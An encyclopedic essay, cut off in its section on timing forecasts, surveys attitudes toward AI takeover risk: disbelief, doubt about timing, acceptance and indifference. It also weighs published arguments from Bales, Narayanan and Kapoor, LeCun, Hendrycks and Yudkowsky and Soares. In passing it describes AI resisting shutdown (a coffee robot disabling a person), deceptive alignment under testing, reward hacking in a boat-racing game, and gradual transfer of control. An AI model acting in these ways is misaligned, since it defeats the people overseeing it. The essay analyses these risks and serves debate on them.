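# Attitudes toward the risk of AI takeover: disbelief, doubt about timing, acceptance and indifference

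## What an AI takeover is, and the questions on which people disagree

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive control over the world's future, against human wishes or without human consent. Humans may or may not survive it. Most writers on the subject have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but large numbers of less capable systems acting together might also take control.

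Some AI researchers and philosophers think the danger is serious enough to deserve a large effort now. Many other people are not worried, for very different reasons. Some think no machine could take over, and others think machines that could are a century or more away. Some would not mind if the right sort of machines replaced us, and some do not think the end of humanity would be a loss at all. Others accept the whole argument for the danger but still think pandemics or climate change should come first. An argument that should persuade one of these groups may not change the others' minds, so it is useful to consider them separately.

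### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This is a little narrower than the definition above. Neither definition covers a group of people who use AI to seize power over everyone else, since some humans are then still in charge. The two differ on cases in which nobody seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a culture that machines mostly produce, which moves too fast for people to follow and turns them from participants into consumers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the wider worry that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives within them. The broader definition counts this as a takeover once AI systems hold decisive control that nobody has agreed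 to. It does not settle the hard question of whether people who willingly adopted each new tool have thereby agreed to the combined result.

Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, which involves things such as getting food and shelter or forming social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can happen without another. For example, an AI that grew rich and hired people at good wages might leave daily life pleasant, or even improve it, while it alone decided where civilisation was going.

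So a takeover could end in at least three ways:

1. Humans survive under AI rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they might stay numerous and prosperous. What makes the loss permanent, on that account, is that no realistic means of regaining influence remains. It is not enough that AI does work that people used to do.
2. Humans die out and AI replaces them with a civilisation that has value of its own, perhaps because the AI systems are moral patients, that is, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake.
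3. Humans die out and nothing of value follows. The machines may stop, or they may carry on busily with nobody at home.

Much of the moral argument depends on whether the machines in a machine civilisation would have inner lives. This may be very hard to observe, because the civilisation might look much the same from the outside either way.

People also disagree about whether replacement is extinction. Suppose that people copy their minds into computers ("uploading"), the copies flourish, and the last biological human dies peacefully some centuries later. Humanity is then extinct if the word means a biological species, but not if it means a line of persons with certain memories, values and projects, who now exist in a different material. The case is harder with AI systems that are not copies of anyone, because they are related to us more as children are to the people who raised them than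 as a person is to their earlier self. People disagree about how much has to carry over for humanity to survive.

The standard definitions do not help much here. Bales quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. A machine civilisation that began on Earth is, on a natural reading, Earth-originating and intelligent. If such a civilisation replaced humanity and went well, this would not be a catastrophe under the second half of the definition, but it would be under the first half if "extinction" means the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. The simplest solution is to use "extinction" for the end of the biological species and ask separately how good the resulting future is, which keeps the moral question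 out of the definition.

### The case for concern, and six questions about it

The case for concern starts from the fact that AI is improving quickly, and that firms and states have strong reasons to keep improving it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources and power. Money, for example, is useful both for curing a disease and for making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily be kind. If both claims are true, and nobody has found a reliable way to give AI goals that include respect for human beings, a sufficiently capable system might have both a reason to take power from us and the means to do so.

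In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review this reasoning under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and stress that it rests on assumptions. Bales himself doubts it. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. A person can reject the argument at any of several steps, and the questions below follow the order of those steps.

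1. Will anyone ever build such AI? To say no is one form of disbelief, the view that AI will not or cannot take over, however long we wait.
2. By when? Doubt about timing is the view that AI able to take over is so distant that it needs no attention now.
3. Could it take over? Some disbelievers leave here. They may hold, for instance, that intelligence is not the same thing as power.
4. Would it? Other disbelievers leave here, because they expect AI to be harmless by nature or expect engineers to make it so in time.
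5. Would that be bad? Conditional acceptance is the view that a takeover would be acceptable or good if certain conditions hold, such as the AI being conscious or treating humans well. Successionism is the form of acceptance on which AI should replace humanity as its successor. Indifference to extinction is the view that the end of humanity would be no loss, or none that gives us reason to act.
6. Does it outrank other problems? Low priority is the view that the risk is real and bad but that other problems come first. It is not indifference. Someone who holds it may care a great deal about human survival.

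The list leaves out fatalism, the view that a takeover would be bad but that nobody can prevent it. A fatalist and a worried person can answer all six questions the same way. They disagree about whether effort makes any difference, which none of the six questions covers. Some fatalists are miserable and others are quite calm.

The philosopher Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* presents the argument in nearly the same order. It uses four premises to conclude that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The first is that it is practically possible to build AI that could do this by then. The second is that if it is possible, incentives and failures of coordination will lead somebody to build it. The third is that aligning such AI, which means giving it goals that fit human ones, looks like a hard technical problem. The fourth is that such AI will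 try to disempower humanity, because doing so would serve a large range of misaligned goals. Dung adds that the conclusion has immense moral significance, but this is not one of the premises, which go only as far as the fourth question. Bales, too, mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be undesirable. That is reasonable in papers about likelihood, but a person who rejects the argument only at the fifth question can accept every premise and remain unconcerned.

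### A worked example with invented figures

It helps to put the questions into a rough formula. Let L be the value lost with humanity, S the value of whatever succeeds it, and w the weight that a person gives to this problem against others, with 1 as full weight. Then:

concern = P(built by a date) × P(takeover if built) × (L − S) × w

Here P stands for probability. The figures in the table are all invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

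| Position | P(built by a date) | P(takeover if built) | L | S | w | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Disbelief | 0.9 | 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Doubt about timing | 0.02 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Acceptance | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifference | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

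Five of the six people end up at or near zero, so a pollster who asked only how worried they were could not tell them apart. Asking for someone's P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, is a popular alternative but does no better. If we count every takeover as doom, the worried person, the accepter, the indifferent person and the person with other priorities all have a P(doom) of 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18.

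These people differ in which term they think is small, so they would respond to different evidence. Suppose that AI suddenly improves much faster than people expected. The timing doubter might raise the first number from 0.02 to 0.9, which would raise concern from 0.4 to 18. The disbeliever in the table already had 0.9 there and would have no reason to change it. Evidence that AI systems gather resources nobody gave them, or evade people trying to shut them down, would matter more to the disbeliever. Neither kind of evidence need trouble the accepter, who would have to learn something about the successor, for instance that it would feel nothing. The indifferent person may agree with everyone about the facts, in which case only a moral argument could change their mind. Someone with other priorities will want to know what an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would achieve on AI takeover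 risk compared with elsewhere.

Concern can also be negative, since a convinced successionist may set S higher than L. If S is 150 and the other figures are the same as the worried person's, concern is −9, meaning that the successionist hopes for a takeover.

One serious limit of the formula is that it scores outcomes and ignores rights and consent. When S equals L, it returns zero even if the AI killed everyone who objected. But a burglar who leaves behind goods of equal value has still committed burglary, and many people would say something similar about a takeover. Domination, in Bales's sense, is roughly this kind of wrong. On his view, power that happens to benefit the people subject to it, but that its holder does not use for their benefit, is still domination, though one must weigh that harm against the benefits. So a person could think the successor as valuable as humanity and still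 object to the takeover.

The other limits mostly concern how the calculation counts outcomes. If humans survive under AI rule, only part of L is lost, so one would have to work out each outcome separately and add the results. A person torn between S = 0 and S = 100 gets an average of 50, the same as someone certain of a half-good successor. The calculation omits the benefits of AI that never takes over. It also omits the chance that effort would help, so the fatalist and the worried person both have a concern of 18, although they would act quite differently.

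### Two published classifications

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a 2023 internet forum post whose author disclaims expertise, sorts the same positions into five groups and coins a name for each. "Fizzlers" think that superintelligence is not coming. "How-skeptics" think it could not take over or destroy the world, and "Why-skeptics" think it would not want to. "Solvabilists" expect someone to remove the danger in time. "Anthropociders" think that a takeover by unaligned AI would be a good thing. Each group disagrees with the worried view on one point and takes the rest as given. The six questions are based on the same principle.

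The fit is not perfect. The Fizzlers include a subgroup of "When-skeptics", so the post puts "never" and "not for a very long time" in one class, although fast progress should weaken the second view more directly than the first. The Fizzlers also include people who are worried about the future because they expect war or ecological collapse to destroy civilisation before AI can. The Anthropociders range from those who see AI as evolutionary progress to those who think humanity is a moral blight. Strictly speaking, this class excludes anyone who thinks extinction is neither good nor bad. The scheme also has no class for people who consider the risk a low priority.

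As the post points out, people also combine weaker versions of these views, and "probabilities multiply". Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 that such AI will be built by the date and 0.05 that it will take over if it is built, thinks the successor would be worth half as much as humanity, and gives the problem half weight. Their concern is then 0.5 × 0.05 × 50 × 0.5, or about 0.6. This person holds none of the positions in the table outright but is nearly as unworried as the people who do. The multiplication is sound only if each figure takes the earlier ones as given, so that doubts resting on the same reason are not counted twice.

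In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) instead sorts some thirty-five objections to concern about AI by subject, under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list is a useful catalogue, but its headings group different kinds of views together and separate similar ones. "Too Far", a forecast about timing, is listed under priorities with "Something Else is More Important", which is a comparison of causes. Under ethics, "Let the Smarter Beings Win", the view that our replacement would be welcome, is listed with "Superintelligence is Benevolence", a prediction that AI will be nice to us, which fails as an objection if AI turns out not to be.

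Consciousness is a similar case. Yampolskiy dismisses the objection that AI cannot be conscious, arguing that a system can be dangerous without having experiences. This seems right as a point about P(takeover if built). For the accepter, however, consciousness may determine S, in which case it matters a great deal.

### Scepticism or denial

Yampolskiy takes his terms from the debate over climate change. He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the dangers, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. It then sorts the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings that include the word "illusion".

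This definition assumes that the doubt is unwarranted, which is what the two sides dispute, and it leaves no room for an objection that is correct. The appeal to consensus is also weak. In one passage Yampolskiy describes it as the consensus of the AI safety community, and people tend to join that community because they are already worried. He responds to the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that one cannot vote on the truth, which is fair but applies equally to the consensus of the AI safety community.

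AI scientists have not reached a consensus on the risk of takeover like the one climate scientists have reached on climate change. Bales notes that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, are split. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously. Yampolskiy himself reports that in 2009 a panel of experts convened by the main scientific association for AI was sceptical overall about any large-scale loss of control. If denial means rejecting expert consensus, the people who worried about AI that year might have counted as the deniers.

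Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He thinks that rejecting all risk from existing AI systems is denial, but he accepts "skepticism" as the reasonable word for future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. A takeover is a risk from future superintelligence, so by his own rule most people who disbelieve in a takeover are not deniers. He also correctly observes that AI developers have money and careers at stake. That is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not show that the arguments are wrong. The label "denier" is even odder for people who expect a takeover and welcome it, since they are not denying anything. The word "disbelief" leaves open whether the person is right.

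## Disbelief: arguments that AI will not take over, and the replies

Disbelievers think that AI will not take control. Someone who is sure that AI will never kill everyone may sound like a disbeliever but still expect it to end up in charge. Actual disbelievers may still fear other dangers from AI, such as a terrorist using it to design a virus that kills us all. Archer (2026) rejects the takeover story in the title of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* and adds in the subtitle that the AIs still pose risks.

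Confidence that safety research will succeed is also separate from disbelief. People who expect engineers to make AI harmless are relying on that research and should start worrying if it stalls, while people who think AI is harmless by nature have no reason to fund it. Several well-known arguments for disbelief are, on closer examination, arguments for confidence in engineers. None of the five arguments below depends on superintelligence being too far away to matter, which is a doubt about timing.

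### AI is designed, not evolved

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), argue that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not choose the end. They say human beings want status and power because natural selection is a competition, and those who wanted such things tended to leave more descendants. A machine did not evolve this way and has only the goals its engineers give it, so somebody would have to give it a desire to dominate on purpose. LeCun cites orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling one another. Pinker also finds it odd to imagine an AI brilliant enough to conquer the world but so obtuse that it turns everything into paperclips because somebody asked for paperclips. He thinks balancing one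 goal against others is part of intelligence.

People who worry about AI can accept part of this argument. The claim that intelligence does not choose its own ends is close to the orthogonality thesis, which they use in their own argument. They can also agree that a machine need not feel ambition or resentment, but they argue that it could be dangerous without such feelings because of instrumental convergence.

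The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and that there is a 0.01 chance of a nearby person switching it off on the way. Disabling that person would take time worth 0.001. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 0.999 if it disables them, so disabling them is the better plan. This is true even though the robot has no survival instinct, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is switched off.

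LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or with no way to add more later. This answers the coffee robot example, because a robot that receives a penalty of 1 for harming a person will leave the person alone. But the dispute is now about whether the safeguards would work, so his argument relies on good engineering rather than on the nature of machines.

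The safeguards may be harder to add than this suggests. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour, rather than writing their goals line by line, and then see what the systems have learned. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes an agent that developers trained on a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The agent learned to circle, hitting the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race.

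Hendrycks also disputes the contrast between design and evolution. AI systems vary, developers copy the ones that do well, and the rest fall out of use, which is all that natural selection requires. A company whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may then outperform one whose AI follows the rule "don't break the law", because the first AI has more options. Ruthless AI could emerge this way without anyone setting out to build it. Yampolskiy thinks the strongest point against the sceptics is that someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI.

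So the argument refutes the idea of a robot that hates its makers, but it does not show that AI will not seek power. The reply is limited too, because for an AI with a small task, little time and decent constraints, the drawbacks of seizing power may far outweigh the benefits. Bales's guess that AI will not seek power insatiably looks reasonable for such systems. How many future systems will be like this depends on what people choose to build and how well they can control it.

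### Intelligence is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for disbelief in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so needs neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

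Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They split the usual worry into two steps, in which growing capabilities give AI systems power and that power leads to loss of control. They fully expect capabilities to keep growing. Researchers who worry about takeover tend to think that nobody can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

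They think this is feasible partly because people adopt technology slowly where mistakes are costly. A tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was less useful to doctors who were still deciding. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Operators also have many ways to limit a machine without trusting it. They can audit it, monitor it, give it access only to what its task needs, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

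The essay also makes two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor discount persuasion tests in which people merely say whether they now believe something, or give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. An AI that was superb at changing opinions or raising donations would therefore not strictly refute the second prediction. It would still weaken their case, because an AI seeking power would often need only to persuade people that helping it was in their interest.

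In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they answered the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting anywhere near the best possible. They said they had never tied human ability to biology, and that better tools, including AI, raise what human teams can do. This is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the AI, the AI can hardly beat it by much, and we learn little from the result about an AI working against the team.

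The same guide discusses recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will repeatedly improve its own design. Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, says the opposing camp expects AI that writes its own code to start such a cycle and reach superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so changing its own code cannot remove them. They also judged in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, and the list of their essays in *At a glance* includes one from August 2026 arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. These last two claims are about timing and may become outdated, so the claim about outside limits is the one that matters for disbelief.

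In a further update in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a partial concession by separating their argument about jobs from their argument about safety. Slow adoption explains why AI will not transform the economy overnight, but attackers can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Safety therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan have human attackers in mind, but the point seems to apply equally to an AI that acts against its operators, since it would not wait for organisations to approve its use either.

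Speed and copying make this worse. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, whereas an AI system can be running in a thousand places soon after the first copy works. Hendrycks adds that people will hand power over to AI, so it may not need to seize any. At first, a firm has people check the AI's work carefully. After months without an error, it drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with vague ones and gives the AI access to bank accounts and authority to hire and fire. A firm that refuses to do the same loses business to its rivals.

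Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favor keeping AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's notoriously lax self-driving unit failed. But their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also discusses social media, where competition did not produce safety because it was hard to trace harms to a product. They concede that when a human must approve every decision, the human tends to approve without checking or the firm loses out to a less safe one. The essay leaves out military AI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on an online forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI on most big decisions. If that happened everywhere, it would be hard to say in what sense people were still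 in charge.

Even if every argument in the essay were sound, it would not show that AI will never take over. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome, and a person can accept their median while giving a takeover a one in ten chance. They also say that they do not know what comes after the world they describe, so their disbelief covers only the foreseeable future. Their argument is strong against a sudden seizure of power by a new system, because they identify real obstacles that are often missing from stories of takeover. It is much weaker against a slow transfer of authority that each firm and government has its own reasons to make.

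### Failures will be gradual, and good AI will stop bad AI

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually from roughly the intelligence of a cat, with no single day on which superintelligence arrives, and he expects engineers to correct faults as they appear. He compares this to jet engines, which are now extremely reliable although nobody proved them safe in advance. He also expects other AI systems to help stop any dangerous one that appears. In the exchange with Russell, he claimed that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue AI would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

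Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a machine that takes orders too literally will never get near real power, because it will fail in testing first. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They read cases like the boat that circled its targets as signs that such agents will be ineffective rather than dangerous. On defence, they note that Google has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software so that people can fix them before attackers find them.

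Correcting mistakes as they appear works well when they show up early and leave somebody able to fix them. After a jet crashes, there are still investigators, a manufacturer and an aviation authority, but after a successful AI takeover nobody would have the authority to withdraw the product. One such failure would be enough, so a record of catching smaller ones gives limited reassurance unless the large failure would resemble them.

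A system that understands why people are testing it could behave well until it no longer has to, which people in the field call deceptive alignment. Testing would then remove only the systems that deceive clumsily. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem, and they rightly say that defenders have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the system. They acknowledge that the size of this advantage depends on how well anyone can interpret what they find there.

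For LeCun's guardian machine to work, people must have built it before they need it, it must have resources comparable to those of the AI it is meant to stop, and it must not share that AI's fault. It might share the fault if both were built with the same methods. The rule about specialised machines comes from settings like chess, where both sides must play the same game, but a rogue AI could choose a form of attack that the guardian was not built to handle. Defenders may also lack access to the models they need. When AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could not use the leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

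The argument gives good reason to expect warnings and to invest in defence. But LeCun's conclusion also requires that the warnings be sufficient and that people act on them in time, and the argument gives no reason to believe either.

### A very intelligent AI would be moral

In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen develops the idea that an intelligent being might discover morality, as it can discover mathematics. Nobody could write down a complicated goal in full, so a superintelligence with such a goal would have to learn it by reasoning about what it is aiming at and how its aims fit together. It would also see, more clearly than humans do, that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Petersen suggests that reasoning from this insight might already be ethical reasoning.

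Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related argument in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the case for concern assumes an AI with general intelligence, able to outthink humanity about everything, would never ask whether making paperclips is worth doing, though such an AI could presumably consider that question too.

The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis. An AI that asks whether paperclips are worth making has to answer by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will answer yes. Understanding what people mean by "wrong" does not guarantee good behavior, since many clever people have understood it and done terrible things anyway. These arguments do not prove that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, but they shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that intelligence brings good character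 with it.

Hendrycks makes the burden explicit by listing three premises, all of which the argument needs:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true ones would be good for humans if AI acted on them.
3. An AI that knows about morality will base its decisions on it, and not on other considerations.

Philosophers have long argued about the first premise without settling it. The third faces the problem that selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in humans, and may do so in machines. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.7, taking the earlier ones as given, should give all three together a probability of about 0.34, which is too low to rely on when civilisation is at stake.

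The second premise is the most interesting because it can fail even if the AI is sincerely moral. Hendrycks considers an AI that concludes that it should maximise the pleasure of all sentient beings. It might notice that humans use a lot of space and energy, and replace them with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same resources. An AI that followed Kant would not lie to us or kill us, but it might see no duty to help us live well. John Rawls's theory, in which a just society is one that people would choose if they did not know their place in it, looks more promising. But people who imagine making that choice rarely consider that they might be cows, and an AI might leave humans out in the same way. A takeover by a sincerely moral AI would still count as a takeover, and whether people should object to it is a question about acceptance.

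A disbeliever will also have trouble using both this argument and Pinker's. Pinker thinks a clever machine need not want power because goals are independent of intelligence, but if they are, it need not want to be good either. The argument from morality is the weakest of the five, although Petersen, and Müller and Cannon, show that the orthogonality thesis is less obvious than its defenders sometimes make it sound.

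### Predictions of doom have a poor record

A person might judge warnings of AI takeover by how similar warnings have turned out, without examining how a takeover would happen. This is the outside view, and it is often a sensible way to treat a frightening claim from a stranger. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* recalls that nineteenth-century critics thought the telegraph brought news "too fast for the truth". It adds that every disruptive technology comes with one sales pitch promising paradise and another promising apocalypse. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts an outbreak of alarm about AI safety roughly once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. Sinha blames the language, which encourages people to think of software as a mind that escapes.

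The skeptic Michael Shermer, whom Yampolskiy quotes, objects that a doomsday story needs a long chain of ifs, any of which could fail. Others distrust estimates of the risk. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* responds that there is no empirical way to calculate such a figure for an intelligence that does not yet exist. It also notes that the people who give the warnings often compete in the AI race and have a commercial interest in the rules.

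All this should lower a person's starting estimate of the risk, though it is less clear by how much. Nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record would have failed whether they were foolish or merely early. The choice of comparison also matters. The AI warning resembles the alarm over the telegraph when it is compared with other alarms about new machines, but the risk looks greater when the comparison is with cases in which a more capable group met a less capable one. The list of technologies also includes the atomic bomb, which Mint mentions as an invention whose dangers went far beyond its creators' intentions.

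Evidence can also raise a low starting probability. Suppose someone gives the takeover story one chance in a thousand, then meets evidence that is fifty times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Their probability should rise to about 5 per cent. To avoid this, they must explain why the evidence is weaker than that, which means discussing what AI systems can do and tend to do. They are then making one of the other four arguments instead of taking the outside view. The chain of ifs is limited in a similar way, because a long chain makes one particular story unlikely, but there may be many routes to the same end. Yampolskiy thinks there is no limit to the number of ways people could release a dangerous AI.

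Narayanan and Kapoor have a subtler version of the complaint about numbers. They think catastrophic misalignment is "speculative", since the true risk may be zero and research might show that. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The comparison is helpful, but it supports taking the risk of misalignment seriously until research shows whether it is real, just as astronomers kept watching YR4.

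Both sides have motives for their claims. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than large ones. But AI companies also have good reason to avoid regulation, and Yampolskiy cites the suggestion that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of their own worth. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because readers would like it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. Warnings also don't always bring profit. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 to protest against what he saw as a reckless race.

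The Indian Express dismisses the numbers but concludes that one can reject the prediction and still accept the precaution. The outside view seems to support no more than that. It justifies starting from a low probability, but not keeping it regardless of what one learns.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the bluntest recent statement of the worried view. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. In their view, developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand the result. Training a system to behave in a certain way does not give it the goals its trainers intend. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but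 produced a species that invented contraception. A superintelligence with odd goals would use the Earth's resources, have no need for people, and win any fight against them. They want governments to stop the work worldwide.

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejected its argument. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called it superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Stronger criticism came from people who take the danger seriously but thought the book had failed to prove the claim in its title. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to its comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can observe a model in many situations, look inside it, and retrain it when they dislike what they see. He also thought the book moves too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to one that kills everyone. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that the book's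 case depends on a sudden leap in capability that it never properly defends. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from weaker systems before the strong ones arrive.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate Collier's objection in the book. They argue that however smoothly AI improves, there will be a first time that it could defeat humanity if it tried. Until then, researchers can learn only from systems that could not have won, but their methods have to work on the first system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot go and fix after launch. Max Harms, a colleague at their institute, defended the argument against Collier at length and denied that it requires a sudden leap. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from evolution requires only that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another,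 and evolution does show that this can happen.

The reply to Collier is right in part. Gradual progress does not remove the first dangerous occasion, but it does affect how much that occasion differs from earlier ones. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, methods that worked on one are more likely to work on the next, and a failed takeover attempt might come before a successful one. The space probe would be less worrying if engineers could first send a thousand others, each a little further than the last.

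MacAskill's objection about imperfect goals is harder to answer. An AI whose goals are only somewhat wrong, or one that is averse to risk, might prefer a comfortable arrangement with humans to a war it could lose. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would not expect to lose. That may be true of a single system far more capable than everyone else, but it is much less likely to be true of one among many systems with similar abilities and reasons to report each other.

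The criticism therefore undermines the title's certainty and its word "everyone" much more than the case for concern. MacAskill still thought a takeover was possible after reading the book, and a critic who puts the risk at one in ten instead of near certainty is not a disbeliever. Disbelief requires a reason to think that the first AI able to take control would not do so, or that no AI will ever be able to. The best candidates are still Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on power and LeCun's faith in engineers, and both depend on people continuing to do the necessary work.

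## Doubt about timing: arguments that the danger is too distant to matter now, and the replies

People who are unworried because they think the danger is distant usually believe both that AI able to take control is many decades or even centuries away and that nobody needs to do anything about it now. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as people start saving for a pension at twenty-five though retirement is decades away, so the two claims need to be tested separately.

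### Ng's comparison with Mars

The best-known statement of this view comes from Andrew Ng, who in 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that February, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, but working on it today would not be productive, and evil AI might also be hundreds or even thousands of years away. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had written in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He later argued that people who see a machine do one task well tend to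 assume it knows everything a human who could do that task would know.

Ng had a technical reason for his forecast. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than any human could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that humans learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Yann LeCun made nearly the same argument in November 2026, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere.

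The observation about learning still seems right, but it never supported an estimate like hundreds of years. A machine that learns inefficiently can still become very good if its makers give it enough data and computing power, which is partly how machine translation improved so much after 2015.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists other reasons to expect a late arrival. Chips may stop improving, or training data may run out. Existing methods may peak, forcing researchers to start again with different ones. Estimates that use the human brain to gauge how much computing AI will need may point to a distant date. Large engineering projects also tend to be harder than people expect. These are all sensible reasons to add years to a forecast, but how many years depends on how fast AI is improving.

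### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because the forecasters are dating different things.

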